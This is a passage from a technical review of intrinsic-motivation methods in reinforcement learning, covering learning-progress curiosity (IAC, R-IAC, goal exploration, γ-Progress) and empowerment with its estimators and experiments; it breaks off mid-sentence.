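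A good predictor is also a good compressor, because the agent needs to store only the outcomes that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose the arm has pulled the drawer 1,000 times and half the pulls opened it, in no apparent pattern. Recording the outcomes takes about 1,000 bits. The predictor then learns that the drawer opens exactly when the pull is straight, so it can derive every outcome from the recorded angles. If storing this rule takes 100 bits, the agent's reward is the 900 bits saved. Further pulls bring no reward because the rule already predicts their outcomes.

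An agent in a dark room has nothing left to compress, and an agent watching random static can't compress what it sees, so neither receives any reward. In principle, the same formula avoids both the dark-room problem and the noisy-TV problem. However, what counts as random depends on the learner. A short program can compute the digits of π, but Schmidhuber points out that a learner that only collects statistics on recent digits would predict the next digit no better than chance. Two agents that learn in different ways might therefore explore the same room differently.

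Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, rewarded prediction error. A year later he switched to rewarding improvement in prediction, using a second network that learned to predict how much the first would change. A 1995 version measured progress as a form of information gain, the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation.

Comparing the old and new compressors fairly requires running both on the same data, which here is the agent's entire history so far. This may take many time steps, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that produced it, and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions those were. The rewards also shrink as the agent learns, and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best behaviour under these conditions.

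Schmidhuber also assumes that explaining the past better will help with later tasks, although this can't be determined from the formula. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, found a way to measure progress that took little enough computation for a physical robot. Some earlier systems had compared a robot's latest errors with those just before, even if the robot had changed activities in between. Under such a system, if our arm stopped flipping the disc and started pushing the block, its error would drop from 0.50 to 0.05 and it would receive a reward of 0.45 just for switching. That is more than four times what it could earn by learning about the drawer. To avoid this, a robot needs to compare errors from similar situations,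 but nobody has specified in advance which situations are similar.

Their algorithm, *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (IAC), works this out as it goes along:

1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers, consisting of its sensor readings, the settings of its action and the sensor readings that followed.
2. At first, all experiences belong to a single region. When a region contains more than a set number of them, the algorithm cuts it in two at some value of one sensor reading or action setting, such as the angle of the head. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
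3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from experiences in that region. In the experiments, this predictor simply looked up the most similar past experience.
4. After each action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the list for the region concerned. It calculates progress by comparing the average of about 25 recent errors with the same average 15 attempts earlier.
5. To choose its next action, the robot generates a set of candidates, finds the region to which each belongs and takes the candidate whose region shows the most progress. Typically 35% of the time it acts at random instead, which keeps the other regions' records up to date.

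Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated robot with two wheels, which had to predict its distance from a toy. The robot could make sounds, and the toy's response depended on their pitch. In one range of pitches, the toy moved at random. In a second, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In a third, it stood still, and the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump. Once it had nothing more to learn about them, it moved on to the sounds that kept the toy still. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

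In 100 repetitions, IAC learned to predict the third, interesting case about 2.6 times faster than random action did. However, random action was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions of a typical run, because IAC was focused on the easy sounds.

### The Playground Experiment

For their best-known experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, hit with a leg or only see. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, hit, and crouch to bite. It controlled these movements with five numbers. Three yes-or-no sensors showed whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or detected something swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting only works on an object within reach, or that it had to face a toy to see it swing. Each action took about a second, after which the toys came to rest. The researchers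 give the length of a run as nearly a day in one place and several hours in another.

In the run that they describe in detail, the robot began with random movements, and its activities then appeared in this order:

| Stage | Main activity |
|---|---|
| 1 | Looking around, without biting or hitting |
| 2 | Biting in all directions, mostly at nothing |
| 3 | Hitting, without facing the toy |
| 4 | Looking around near one of the toys |
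| 5 | Biting the toy that it could bite, often successfully |
| 6 | Hitting the toy that it could hit, often successfully |

To find out how typical this was, they trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the algorithm in it 200 times. In 34% of runs, the robot went through the full sequence, first looking, then biting and hitting aimlessly, and later doing each with good aim. It reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and of successful hitting in 78%. The order varied, and in one run accurate hitting came before any other focused activity.

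The experiment became a model for later work because nobody programmed these stages. But the researchers supplied the movements and the sensors, and these explain much of the order in which the stages appeared. Looking requires two settings, biting three and hitting four, so the robot took up the movements roughly in order of how much there was to learn about them. The experiment shows that learning progress can organise exploration on a physical robot. The researchers never gave the robot a task afterwards, so they did not test whether an agent that has explored this way learns tasks faster.

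### When the regions are badly drawn

IAC's results depend on how it divides the robot's experience into regions. If it cuts a promising region in half for no good reason, the robot may explore one half and neglect the other, because it always chooses the region with the most progress. The regions also keep splitting, so exploration narrows to smaller and smaller parts of what the robot could do.

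Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, made four changes to deal with this. Their version chooses regions at random, with a probability that rises with progress:

$$P_n=\frac{LP_n-\min_i LP_i}{\sum_j\big(LP_j-\min_i LP_i\big)}$$

If three regions show progress of 0.10, 0.08 and 0, IAC always picks the first, unless it is acting at random. R-IAC picks the first 56% of the time and the second 44%. It also keeps the original region after a split and keeps measuring progress there, so a bad split does less damage. It splits regions where this best separates fast progress from slow, whereas IAC ignores progress when splitting. In about 10% of its actions, R-IAC chooses a region by progress and then the action in that region with the largest expected error.

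Baranes and Oudeyer report that R-IAC far outperformed IAC at learning a complex space in which only a small part was learnable but not trivial. Like IAC, R-IAC looks only one action ahead, so it could not plan an uninformative trip across a room to reach the drawer it would learn the most from.

### From predicting outcomes to reaching goals

Rewarding progress in prediction can still attract an agent to things it will never control, such as the patch of sunlight on the arm's table. Another option is to reward progress in *competence*. The agent sets itself a goal, such as moving the cup to a certain spot, and receives a reward if it gets closer than it did on earlier attempts. Trying to move the sunlight earns no reward because the agent never gets better at it.

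Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a general method for this. In their main version, the agent first chooses an object and then picks a random goal for it, usually a position or a path. It searches its memory for the movement that came closest to producing that result, alters the movement slightly and tries it. Then it records what happened to every object, not just the one it was aiming for. An attempt to push the cup left that sends it right is a failure, but it teaches the agent how to push the cup right. Progress towards goal $g$ is

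$$r=f_g(\tau)-f_g(\tau')$$

where $\tau$ is the new attempt, $\tau'$ is the earlier attempt at the most similar goal, and $f_g$ is the distance between outcome and goal, with a minus sign so that closer is better. If the cup ended up 12 cm from the target last time and 5 cm from it this time, the progress is 7 cm.

The random alterations make this measurement unreliable, since a worse result may only mean that the alteration was bad. The agent therefore repeats its best known movement unaltered in 20% of trials, and updates its estimate of progress only in those trials. Unlike re-testing a network, which takes computing time, re-testing a skill uses up real attempts.

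A *bandit* algorithm chooses the object. Such algorithms divide attempts among options while learning how much reward each one gives. Here the reward is the agent's recent average progress with the object. The agent usually chooses an object with a probability that depends on this average, but 20% of the time it chooses one at random, because a previously unlearnable object may have become learnable.

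#### Learning to use tools

Forestier and colleagues tested the method in three settings where an agent had to master one object to reach the next. A simulated arm could grab a stick and use it to drag a toy that was out of reach. In a *Minecraft* scene, the agent had to find a pickaxe, break through blocks with it and push a cart that stood behind them. In the third setting, a physical humanoid robot could move two joysticks, one of which controlled a smaller robot that could push a ball. All three settings also contained objects that the agent could not influence.

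Random actions never moved the cart in more than 800,000 attempts at the *Minecraft* scene. But an agent practising movement found the pickaxe in about 10% of attempts, one practising with the pickaxe broke blocks in about 1%, and one practising with the blocks reached the cart in about 8%.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing what to practise. The table shows the median share of possible positions to which agents moved each object. For the cart, it shows the number of different outcomes instead.

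| Object | Final object only | Random choice | Learning progress | Order set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick (simulation) | 0% | 36% | 61% | 67% |
| Toy (simulation) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Pickaxe (*Minecraft*) | 7% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Cart (*Minecraft*) | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Right joystick (robot) | 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| Ball (robot) | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Agents that practised only with the final object (the toy, the cart or the ball) barely improved, even with that object. This is some of the best evidence that an agent shouldn't start with the goal its designers care about. But much of the benefit came from practising with a variety of objects, even when the agent chose them at random. When the researchers removed the uncontrollable objects from the simulation, random choice did about as well as learning progress. In this simulation, learning progress helped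 mainly by stopping the agent from wasting time on objects it couldn't move.

The results in the table also measure exploration, not skill. When the researchers asked the *Minecraft* agents to push the cart to particular places, the median success rate was 11% with learning progress and 9% with random choice, a difference that chance could explain.

Other parts of the design mattered at least as much. When the agent altered a movement, it normally kept the part before the object began to move, so that it would still grab the stick before trying something new with it. Without this rule, the median share of stick positions reached dropped from 62% to 13%. Dividing the goals by object was just as important. Agents that set goals for all objects at once, such as moving one toy left and another right, reached only 11% of the stick's positions, and on the physical robot they explored little except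 their own hand. The designers supplied this division, along with sensors that reported each object's position, whereas an agent with only a camera would have to find the objects itself.

Even with a sensible division, an agent can make progress on something unimportant, because learning progress does not measure how useful the learning will be. The physical robot set itself goals for the whole path of its hand, and an arm can learn to trace a great many paths. Its progress with the hand therefore stayed high for a long time, although it had much more to discover with the joysticks.

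### Estimating progress with deep networks

Re-testing is even more demanding with deep networks, because each copy of the model may have millions of weights. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) describe an ideal reward, the fall in the model's error on a fixed set of test situations. An agent can't use it, because running the test after every step would take too long and nobody knows which situations to include for an unfamiliar environment. Earlier methods used only recent experience to compare the current model with the model from δ updates ago. This requires storing all the versions in between, which Kim and colleagues consider impractical for δ above 3. Over so few updates, a model may improve so little at something difficult that the agent stops trying to learn it.

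Their solution, *γ-Progress*, keeps just one old model, whose weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are a running average of past weights:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}},\qquad r=\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{old}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

The reward is the old model's loss minus the new model's loss on the same experience. With γ at 0.9995, the old model's weights are an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates, but storing them takes no more memory than a second network. Averaging also smooths out some of the noise.

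The researchers tested γ-Progress in a virtual room where the agent could only turn to look at different things. In one version, a ball in one corner kept still, another moved back and forth, and a third moved at random. The fourth corner held something more lifelike, such as one ball chasing another or a ball that hid when the agent looked at it. Of the eight lifelike behaviours tested, γ-Progress needed less experience than every alternative in seven and ended with the lowest error in six. The alternatives included random network distillation and ensemble disagreement.

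These results come from the best five of ten runs, so they are weak evidence of reliability. The agent also received the positions of visible objects directly and didn't have to learn to perceive them. Kim and colleagues found that disagreement could remain high for random motion because, unlike the idealised ensemble in the television example, networks learning something complicated do not always converge on the same answer.

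A single large network can also forget. Suppose that training on the drawer damages the network's knowledge of blocks, so that its error there rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The arm isn't pushing blocks at the time, so this increase isn't counted as negative progress. When the arm returns to the blocks, the error falls back to 0.05, and a comparison of old and new models on recent experience counts this as progress of 0.15, more than the drawer was yielding. The arm could go back and forth between the two, collecting rewards for relearning. Some relearning is useful, since the arm needs to know about blocks, but the reward no longer distinguishes it from learning something new.

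Testing on the whole history, as Schmidhuber proposed, would reveal the damage when it happened. Oudeyer and colleagues avoided much of it by giving each region its own predictor, which practice elsewhere could not overwrite. Keeping a separate record of errors for each activity does not solve the problem if the activities share a network. When the arm returned to the blocks, the first new errors would be higher than the last old ones, so progress would look negative and the arm would leave just when it needed practice.

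*Beyond Noisy-TVs* presents a newer estimator, Learning Progress Monitoring, which does not keep an old model at all. It trains a second network $g$ to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would have made in a given situation. The reward is the difference between that prediction and the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$r_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\log e_t$$

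Here $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action and $e_t$ the current squared error. If the outcome is pure noise, the two terms are equal on average, so the average reward is zero. The researchers prove, for a simple kind of random noise, that an idealised version of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Comparing with a single old model gives no such guarantee, and the result can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

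One test used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the agents explored, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
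| Prediction error with a learned description | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress agent least, but without noise, ensemble disagreement and the learned description both explored more. With noise, the learning-progress agent's lead over disagreement was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Similarly, in a three-room maze, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places when a wall showed static or when standing still brought up random pictures, but a different method did slightly better when neither was present.

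With a task reward added, the learning-progress method scored highest in four of six Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million. Using learning progress with deep networks therefore no longer takes too much computation, as Burda and colleagues believed it did in 2018. Its usefulness depends on how much of the environment is unlearnable.

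### Intermediate difficulty as a cheaper substitute

Measuring how good an agent is at something takes fewer attempts than measuring how fast it is improving. If the arm succeeds in about half of its attempts at a goal, 20 attempts give its success rate to within about 11 percentage points (one standard error). The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 16 points, and the improvement itself may be only 5 or 10. Designers can therefore save a good deal of practice by choosing goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those with the largest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This expression is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at a success rate of one half.

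Choosing activities of intermediate difficulty often gives similar results to seeking learning progress. Baranes and Oudeyer note that an agent seeking learning progress tends to end up with such activities, since it soon stops progressing at trivial ones and never starts at impossible ones. But an activity can be of intermediate difficulty without offering any learning progress. If the arm sets itself the goal of landing the disc with its painted side up, it will succeed half the time however long it practises, and that success rate scores highest. It would therefore choose the disc over the drawer, just as an agent seeking prediction error would. A weak gripper that drops every second block would cause the same problem. Using difficulty as a substitute is safest where success depends mainly on skill that the agent can still acquire, as in many simulators. In a cluttered room, the arm would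 still have to check from time to time whether its practice was making any difference.

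## Empowerment: measuring how many outcomes an agent can bring about

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its present state. Unlike rewards for curiosity and learning progress, it doesn't fade once the agent has learned what it can about its surroundings. A robot arm with a perfect model of its table would still have more empowerment with a block within reach than with all the blocks on the floor.

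Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They wanted a single quantity that would apply equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would prefer to own one even when they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. The review describes empowerment as a complement to curiosity. Empowerment identifies good states to be in once the agent knows how its surroundings work, but it is not designed to make the agent explore.

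### Definition and values in a small world

The empowerment of a state $s$ is the channel capacity from the agent's action $A$ to the state $S'$ that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S'\mid s)$$

The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the state, the environment and the agent's body, but not on how the agent usually acts. The agent can calculate it without carrying out any of the actions.

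If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. From an open cell, it can reach five cells in one step. From a corner, it can reach only three, because two of the moves run into walls and leave it in place.

| Situation | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
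|---|---|---|
| Open cell, one step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner, one step | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open cell, two steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner, two steps | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switch that goes the wrong way one time in ten | 2 | 0.53 bits |
| Pure noise | any number | 0 bits |

For two steps, we treat each pair of moves as one action. The agent has 25 such pairs, but from an open cell they lead to only 13 different cells, since going north and then east ends in the same place as going east and then north.

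The switch has two positions, and the agent has one action for each. Each action has a one in ten chance of producing the wrong position. If the agent uses both actions equally often, the position has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the action still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the position, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. The errors therefore reduce its control by almost half. If the position were pure noise, empowerment would be zero, as on the shaking table.

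### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes no longer works when actions are unreliable, because the best way of choosing among them is not obvious. The standard method for finding it is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which two information theorists published separately in 1972:

1. Give every action the same probability $p(a)$.
2. For each action, calculate how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome:

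$$d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'\mid s,b)}$$

3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of $d(a)$, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops rising.

Suppose the arm can push a cup in three ways. One push always sends it left, another always sends it right, and an unreliable one sends it either way with equal probability. At first the cup goes left half the time and right half the time, so $d$ is 1 for each reliable push and 0 for the unreliable one. Each update doubles the weight of the reliable pushes relative to the unreliable one, which adds nothing to the arm's control. The unreliable push's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/9 and continues toward zero, while the estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80 to 0.89, approaching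 1 bit.

Calculating empowerment requires the probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which an agent has to get from a world model. *Active Inference* (2026) therefore distinguishes *objective empowerment*, calculated from the true probabilities, from *subjective empowerment*, calculated from the agent's beliefs about them. The difference matters most in unfamiliar places. If the arm has hardly ever touched the drawer, its model will predict that the drawer moves almost at random, and the arm's subjective empowerment there will be low. An arm that sought only empowerment would then avoid the drawer and never discover the error. This supports the proposal to train prediction before, or at least alongside, the search for options.

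### Looking further ahead

Looking only one step ahead can miss control that an agent has. Belikov gives the example of a machine that takes two inputs in a row, each 0 or 1. Its display shows 0 until the second input, then shows 1 if the two inputs were different and 0 if they were the same (XOR). The first input has no visible effect, so it carries 0 bits. If the agent chose that input at random and has forgotten it, the second input also carries 0 bits, because either choice produces a 1 half the time. But an agent that plans both inputs together controls the display completely, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

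*n-step empowerment* deals with this by treating a sequence of $n$ actions as the input to the channel and the final state as the output. The number of sequences grows exponentially with $n$. With five actions and 15 steps, there are more than 30 billion.

Long horizons also make the measure less informative. In an open room of 10 by 10 cells, an agent can get from any cell to any other within 18 steps. Its 18-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, in every cell, which gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere sees no structure in its world.

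*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* proposes *discounted empowerment*, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives less weight to the longer ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+k})}I(A_{t:t+k};S_{t+k+1}\mid s_t)$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, the first two terms sum to 4.17 bits for an open cell and 2.87 for a corner. Once a horizon is long enough that every cell has the same value, it adds the same amount to each cell's total, so the shorter horizons determine which cells rank highest. The designers have to choose λ instead of a horizon, which has much the same effect.

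### Early experiments

Salge and colleagues recount that Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. With a horizon of five steps, the values ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). Cells with high empowerment also tended to be closer, on average, to the other cells in the maze. This relationship can't hold in every environment, because the calculation leaves out everything more than five steps away.

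In another experiment, a box sat in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it went, empowerment was highest near the box. When it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. The agent could move the box equally well in both cases, but doing so added to its empowerment only when it could see the result. A box that the agent could not move was an obstacle, and lowered the empowerment of the cells around it.

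In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani let agents rebuild their surroundings in a small world of blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. An agent had 12 actions, including picking up a block and putting it down. Before each move, it estimated the empowerment of every state it could reach next and chose the action that led to the highest estimate. For each estimate, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in an exact model of the world and counted the different places where it ended up.

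The same rule produced different structures depending on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build something like a staircase. One that could fly treated blocks as obstacles and removed them. One that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole.

In a second world, a stream of lava cut the climbing agent off from most of the ground. The agent typically picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It received no reward for crossing or penalty for dying. But a dead agent has zero empowerment because it can't move, so avoiding the lava preserved the agent's ability to bring about different outcomes.

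These agents received an exact model of their world, so the experiments show what empowerment favours but not whether an agent could learn to calculate it. They also show that empowerment can give a state credit for an option that would eliminate most of the others. The agent that could not climb counted the places underground among its options, although it would have been trapped there.

### Estimating empowerment by guessing the action

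An agent that sees through a camera and moves continuously cannot try every action sequence, so deep-learning methods usually estimate empowerment by training a network to identify which action the agent took from its outcome. If the network does this accurately, different actions must have different effects.

Because mutual information is symmetric, we can calculate it from the uncertainty about the action instead of the outcome:

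$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$$

The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent knows the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ with which it acts. The second requires the true probability $p(a\mid s,s')$ that action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, which it does not know. We therefore train an *inverse model* $q(a\mid s,s')$ to approximate it. Writing $p$ as $q$ times the ratio $p/q$ and separating the logarithms gives

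$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')-\log_2\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')-\log_2\pi(a\mid s)\big]\le I(A;S'\mid s)\le\mathcal{E}(s)$$

The quantity on the left is a *variational lower bound*, and the expression inside its brackets can serve as the intrinsic reward for a single step. Training the inverse model on the agent's own experience shrinks the KL term, which brings the bound closer to the mutual information. Training the policy brings the mutual information closer to the empowerment.

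An agent that chooses equally among its five actions gives each a probability of 1/5. In an open cell, a well-trained inverse model always identifies the action, so $q$ is 1 and the reward is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, which equals the empowerment. In the corner, three of the actions leave the agent in place and the model can't tell them apart. The reward for each of these is $\log_2(5/3)$, or 0.74 bits, while the reward for each of the two real moves is still 2.32. The average is 1.37 bits, less than the corner's empowerment of 1.58, because the agent too often chooses actions that leave it in place. An untrained model that gives every action a probability of 1/5 would produce a reward of 0 anywhere, however much control the agent had.

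A model could instead predict the outcome from the action, but Belikov points out that this is usually harder. The model has to cover the whole range of possible next states, and a simple network that outputs one average and a spread will place its prediction between the real possibilities. The inverse model, which predicts the action from the outcome, normally has far fewer possible answers.

### The control an agent could have and the control it exerts

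An agent that always moves north is fully predictable, so its actions carry 0 bits of information. In an open cell, it could still have chosen any of five actions, so the cell's empowerment is 2.32 bits. Papers do not always distinguish these two quantities. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the most control available from a state its *potential empowerment*, and the control that a particular set of behaviours achieves there *effective empowerment*. In the paper's example, a hiker seeking potential empowerment climbs to a mountain's peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while a hiker seeking effective empowerment takes a different trail down each time.

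Their formal definitions use *skills*, which are behaviours that one policy produces when it receives different values of an extra input $z$:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\pi}(s)=I_{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s),\qquad \mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{\pi}\mathcal{E}_{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\pi}$ is the effective empowerment of the policy π, $\mathcal{E}$ is the potential empowerment, and $S_+$ is the state at a random future time, with later times less likely. Most skill-discovery methods increase effective empowerment. The SEE algorithm from *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses skills to estimate potential empowerment and then seeks it.

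Skills can react to what happens along the way (*closed-loop* control), whereas the original definition of n-step empowerment assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance (*open-loop* control). Suppose a lever opens a door when pulled and closes it when pushed, but half the time it works in reverse, and a lamp shows which way it is working. A robot arm that must decide before seeing the lamp has no control over whether the door ends up open, so its empowerment over the door is 0 bits. If it sees the lamp first, it has complete control, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that the choice between the two would make little difference in most situations. That seems doubtful for a robot in a cluttered room, where very few plans work without correction.

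Reacting creates another difficulty, because an agent's actions can match the world without affecting it. In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer draws cards at random and stacks them on a table, and a robot waves its left hand for red and its right hand for black. After ten cards, anyone can work out all ten waves from the stack. The mutual information between the waves and the stack is 10 bits, even though the robot did not influence the cards.

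Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, avoid this by using *directed information*, which counts only what the actions up to each step reveal beyond the earlier states:

$$I(A\to S\mid s)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid S_{0:t-1})$$

The earlier states already include the card the robot is looking at, so its wave adds nothing to the total, which is 0. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all policies that react to the past. It is at least as large as the open-loop value because a policy can ignore what it sees.

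### Unlimited values

In continuous worlds, unlike grids, empowerment can grow without limit as sensors become more precise. Suppose an arm can place a cup anywhere along a one-metre line with perfect accuracy. If its camera reads the position to the nearest centimetre, the arm can produce about 100 different outcomes, or 6.64 bits. A reading to the nearest millimetre gives 9.97 bits, and with unlimited precision the empowerment is infinite. In a simulator without noise, nearly every action sequence produces a slightly different outcome, so all states receive about the same maximum value and the measure cannot be used to distinguish between them.

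The usual repair is to add noise to the observations or the actions, so that outcomes very close together count as the same. The designers must also limit the size of the actions, or the agent could overcome the noise by making ever larger movements. For a system that is roughly linear, with noise that follows a normal distribution, the capacity is then

$$C=\max_{P_i}\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2(1+g_iP_i),\qquad\sum_iP_i\le P$$

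Each $i$ is an independent direction in which the agent can change the outcome, $g_i$ is how strongly its actions affect the outcome in that direction relative to the noise, and $P$ is the total power available. The *water-filling* algorithm finds the best way to divide $P$ among the directions. It gives power to the strongest direction until a little more power would achieve just as much in the next strongest, and then shares power between them.

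This makes the calculation fast, but the limits that the designers choose can change the agent's behaviour. Salge and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum with a motor. With modest power, the pendulum typically swung itself up and balanced upright, which engineers usually want, although nobody had given it that goal. With more power, states around the lowest position also became attractive, and the pendulum could stay there. The ranking of states may reverse because a stronger motor can make use of several directions of movement, not just the one in which its actions have the most effect. The upright pendulum is therefore weaker evidence that empowerment finds useful states than it first appears.

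### Control over things that don't matter

Empowerment keeps an agent from pursuing noise, but not from pursuing trivial things it can control. Suppose the arm's room contains a dial that has 1,024 settings but does nothing. The dial offers 10 bits of empowerment, more than a block that the arm could push to any of 13 places. Belikov compares an agent fixated on a trivial switch to a person addicted to a computer game.

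Belikov thinks that no change to the agent is likely to solve this, and suggests limiting its energy instead. Every action would use energy, and the motors would become unreliable when little was left. Since unreliable motors reduce empowerment, the agent would have to leave the dial to recharge. That might well teach it to find its charger, but it could then go straight back to the dial. The limit would interrupt the fixation without making anything else more attractive. Belikov has proposed an experiment on energy limits but has not yet run it.

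Designers can also choose which parts of the state count towards empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix $C$ to select the relevant components of the state $X$, and empowerment depends only on the result, $Y=CX$. If $C$ leaves out the dial's setting, the agent gains no empowerment merely from being able to set the dial. When Ji, Lin and colleagues applied SEE to the survival game Crafter, they counted only the items the agent was carrying. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill in a controlled way.

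The choice of variables can matter more than the formula. In the experiment with the box, it determined whether the agent had any reason to approach the box. But a designer who includes tools and leaves out dials is using knowledge of what is likely to be useful, and the proposal is appealing because the first stage of training should need little such knowledge. Even so, selecting variables is much less work than writing a reward for each task, and one selection may serve many tasks.

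Ji, Levine and colleagues have proved that, in worlds with a finite number of states, states with high potential empowerment lie at the centre of what the agent can reach. They also proved that a state's empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a task it learns about later. These results support a hypothesis that researchers had held for years on the basis of examples such as the maze.

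The guarantee assumes that the possible tasks are spread evenly, with no kind of outcome more likely to matter than another. Without that assumption, a highly empowered state may give the agent no advantage. In continuous worlds, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow arbitrarily little adaptation. For instance, an arm might be able to place a cup very precisely within one square millimetre, while every task depends on which side of the table the cup is on. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reach a similar result by constructing environments where the highest empowerment comes from controlling things irrelevant to every goal. The problem is therefore not limited to the dial, because empowerment measures how many differences an agent can make, whether or not they are useful for its tasks.

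### Estimating empowerment from recordings

Most estimators need the agent to act while it learns, which is slow and can damage a real robot. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first method to estimate potential empowerment from recordings alone. The recordings can come from any source and contain states, actions and the states that followed, but no rewards.

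Effective empowerment depends on where each skill would lead, but no recordings of the skills exist. Garg and colleagues therefore learn from single steps. The states a skill will visit are the present state plus those it will visit from the next state. A network can therefore learn long-term predictions by making its estimates for neighbouring states consistent with each other, even if no recording shows the whole path. At the same time, they train a policy with 50 skills to make the skills' predicted futures as easy to tell apart as possible. A penalty keeps the policy's actions close to those in the recordings, because the predictions are unreliable for untried actions.

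The policy's actions also include a small amount of noise. Without it, two skills whose paths differed only slightly would count as completely different, and every state could reach the maximum of about 5.6 bits.

In continuous environments nobody can calculate the true values, so the researchers checked whether the estimates were plausible. For a simulated four-legged robot with a ball, empowerment was highest around the ball and dropped when the robot kicked it away. In a maze, it was highest at the junctions and dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. For a robot arm, empowerment rose as the gripper approached a cube and fell while the arm carried it, because the gripper had to stay closed. Four existing estimators, adapted to recorded data, did not produce comparable maps of empowerment, and one gave nearly every state the maximum value.

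The researchers then used the estimates to guide an agent that was learning to reach goals in the same environments. They gave each action a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached at any point in the attempt, so the agent lost none of the bonus by leaving a junction. Simply rewarding empowerment might have kept it there for ever. The bonus shrank to zero halfway through training.

They tested nine combinations of a task and a set of recordings, with five runs each. The bonus improved on the same agent without it in five combinations, and made little difference in the other four:

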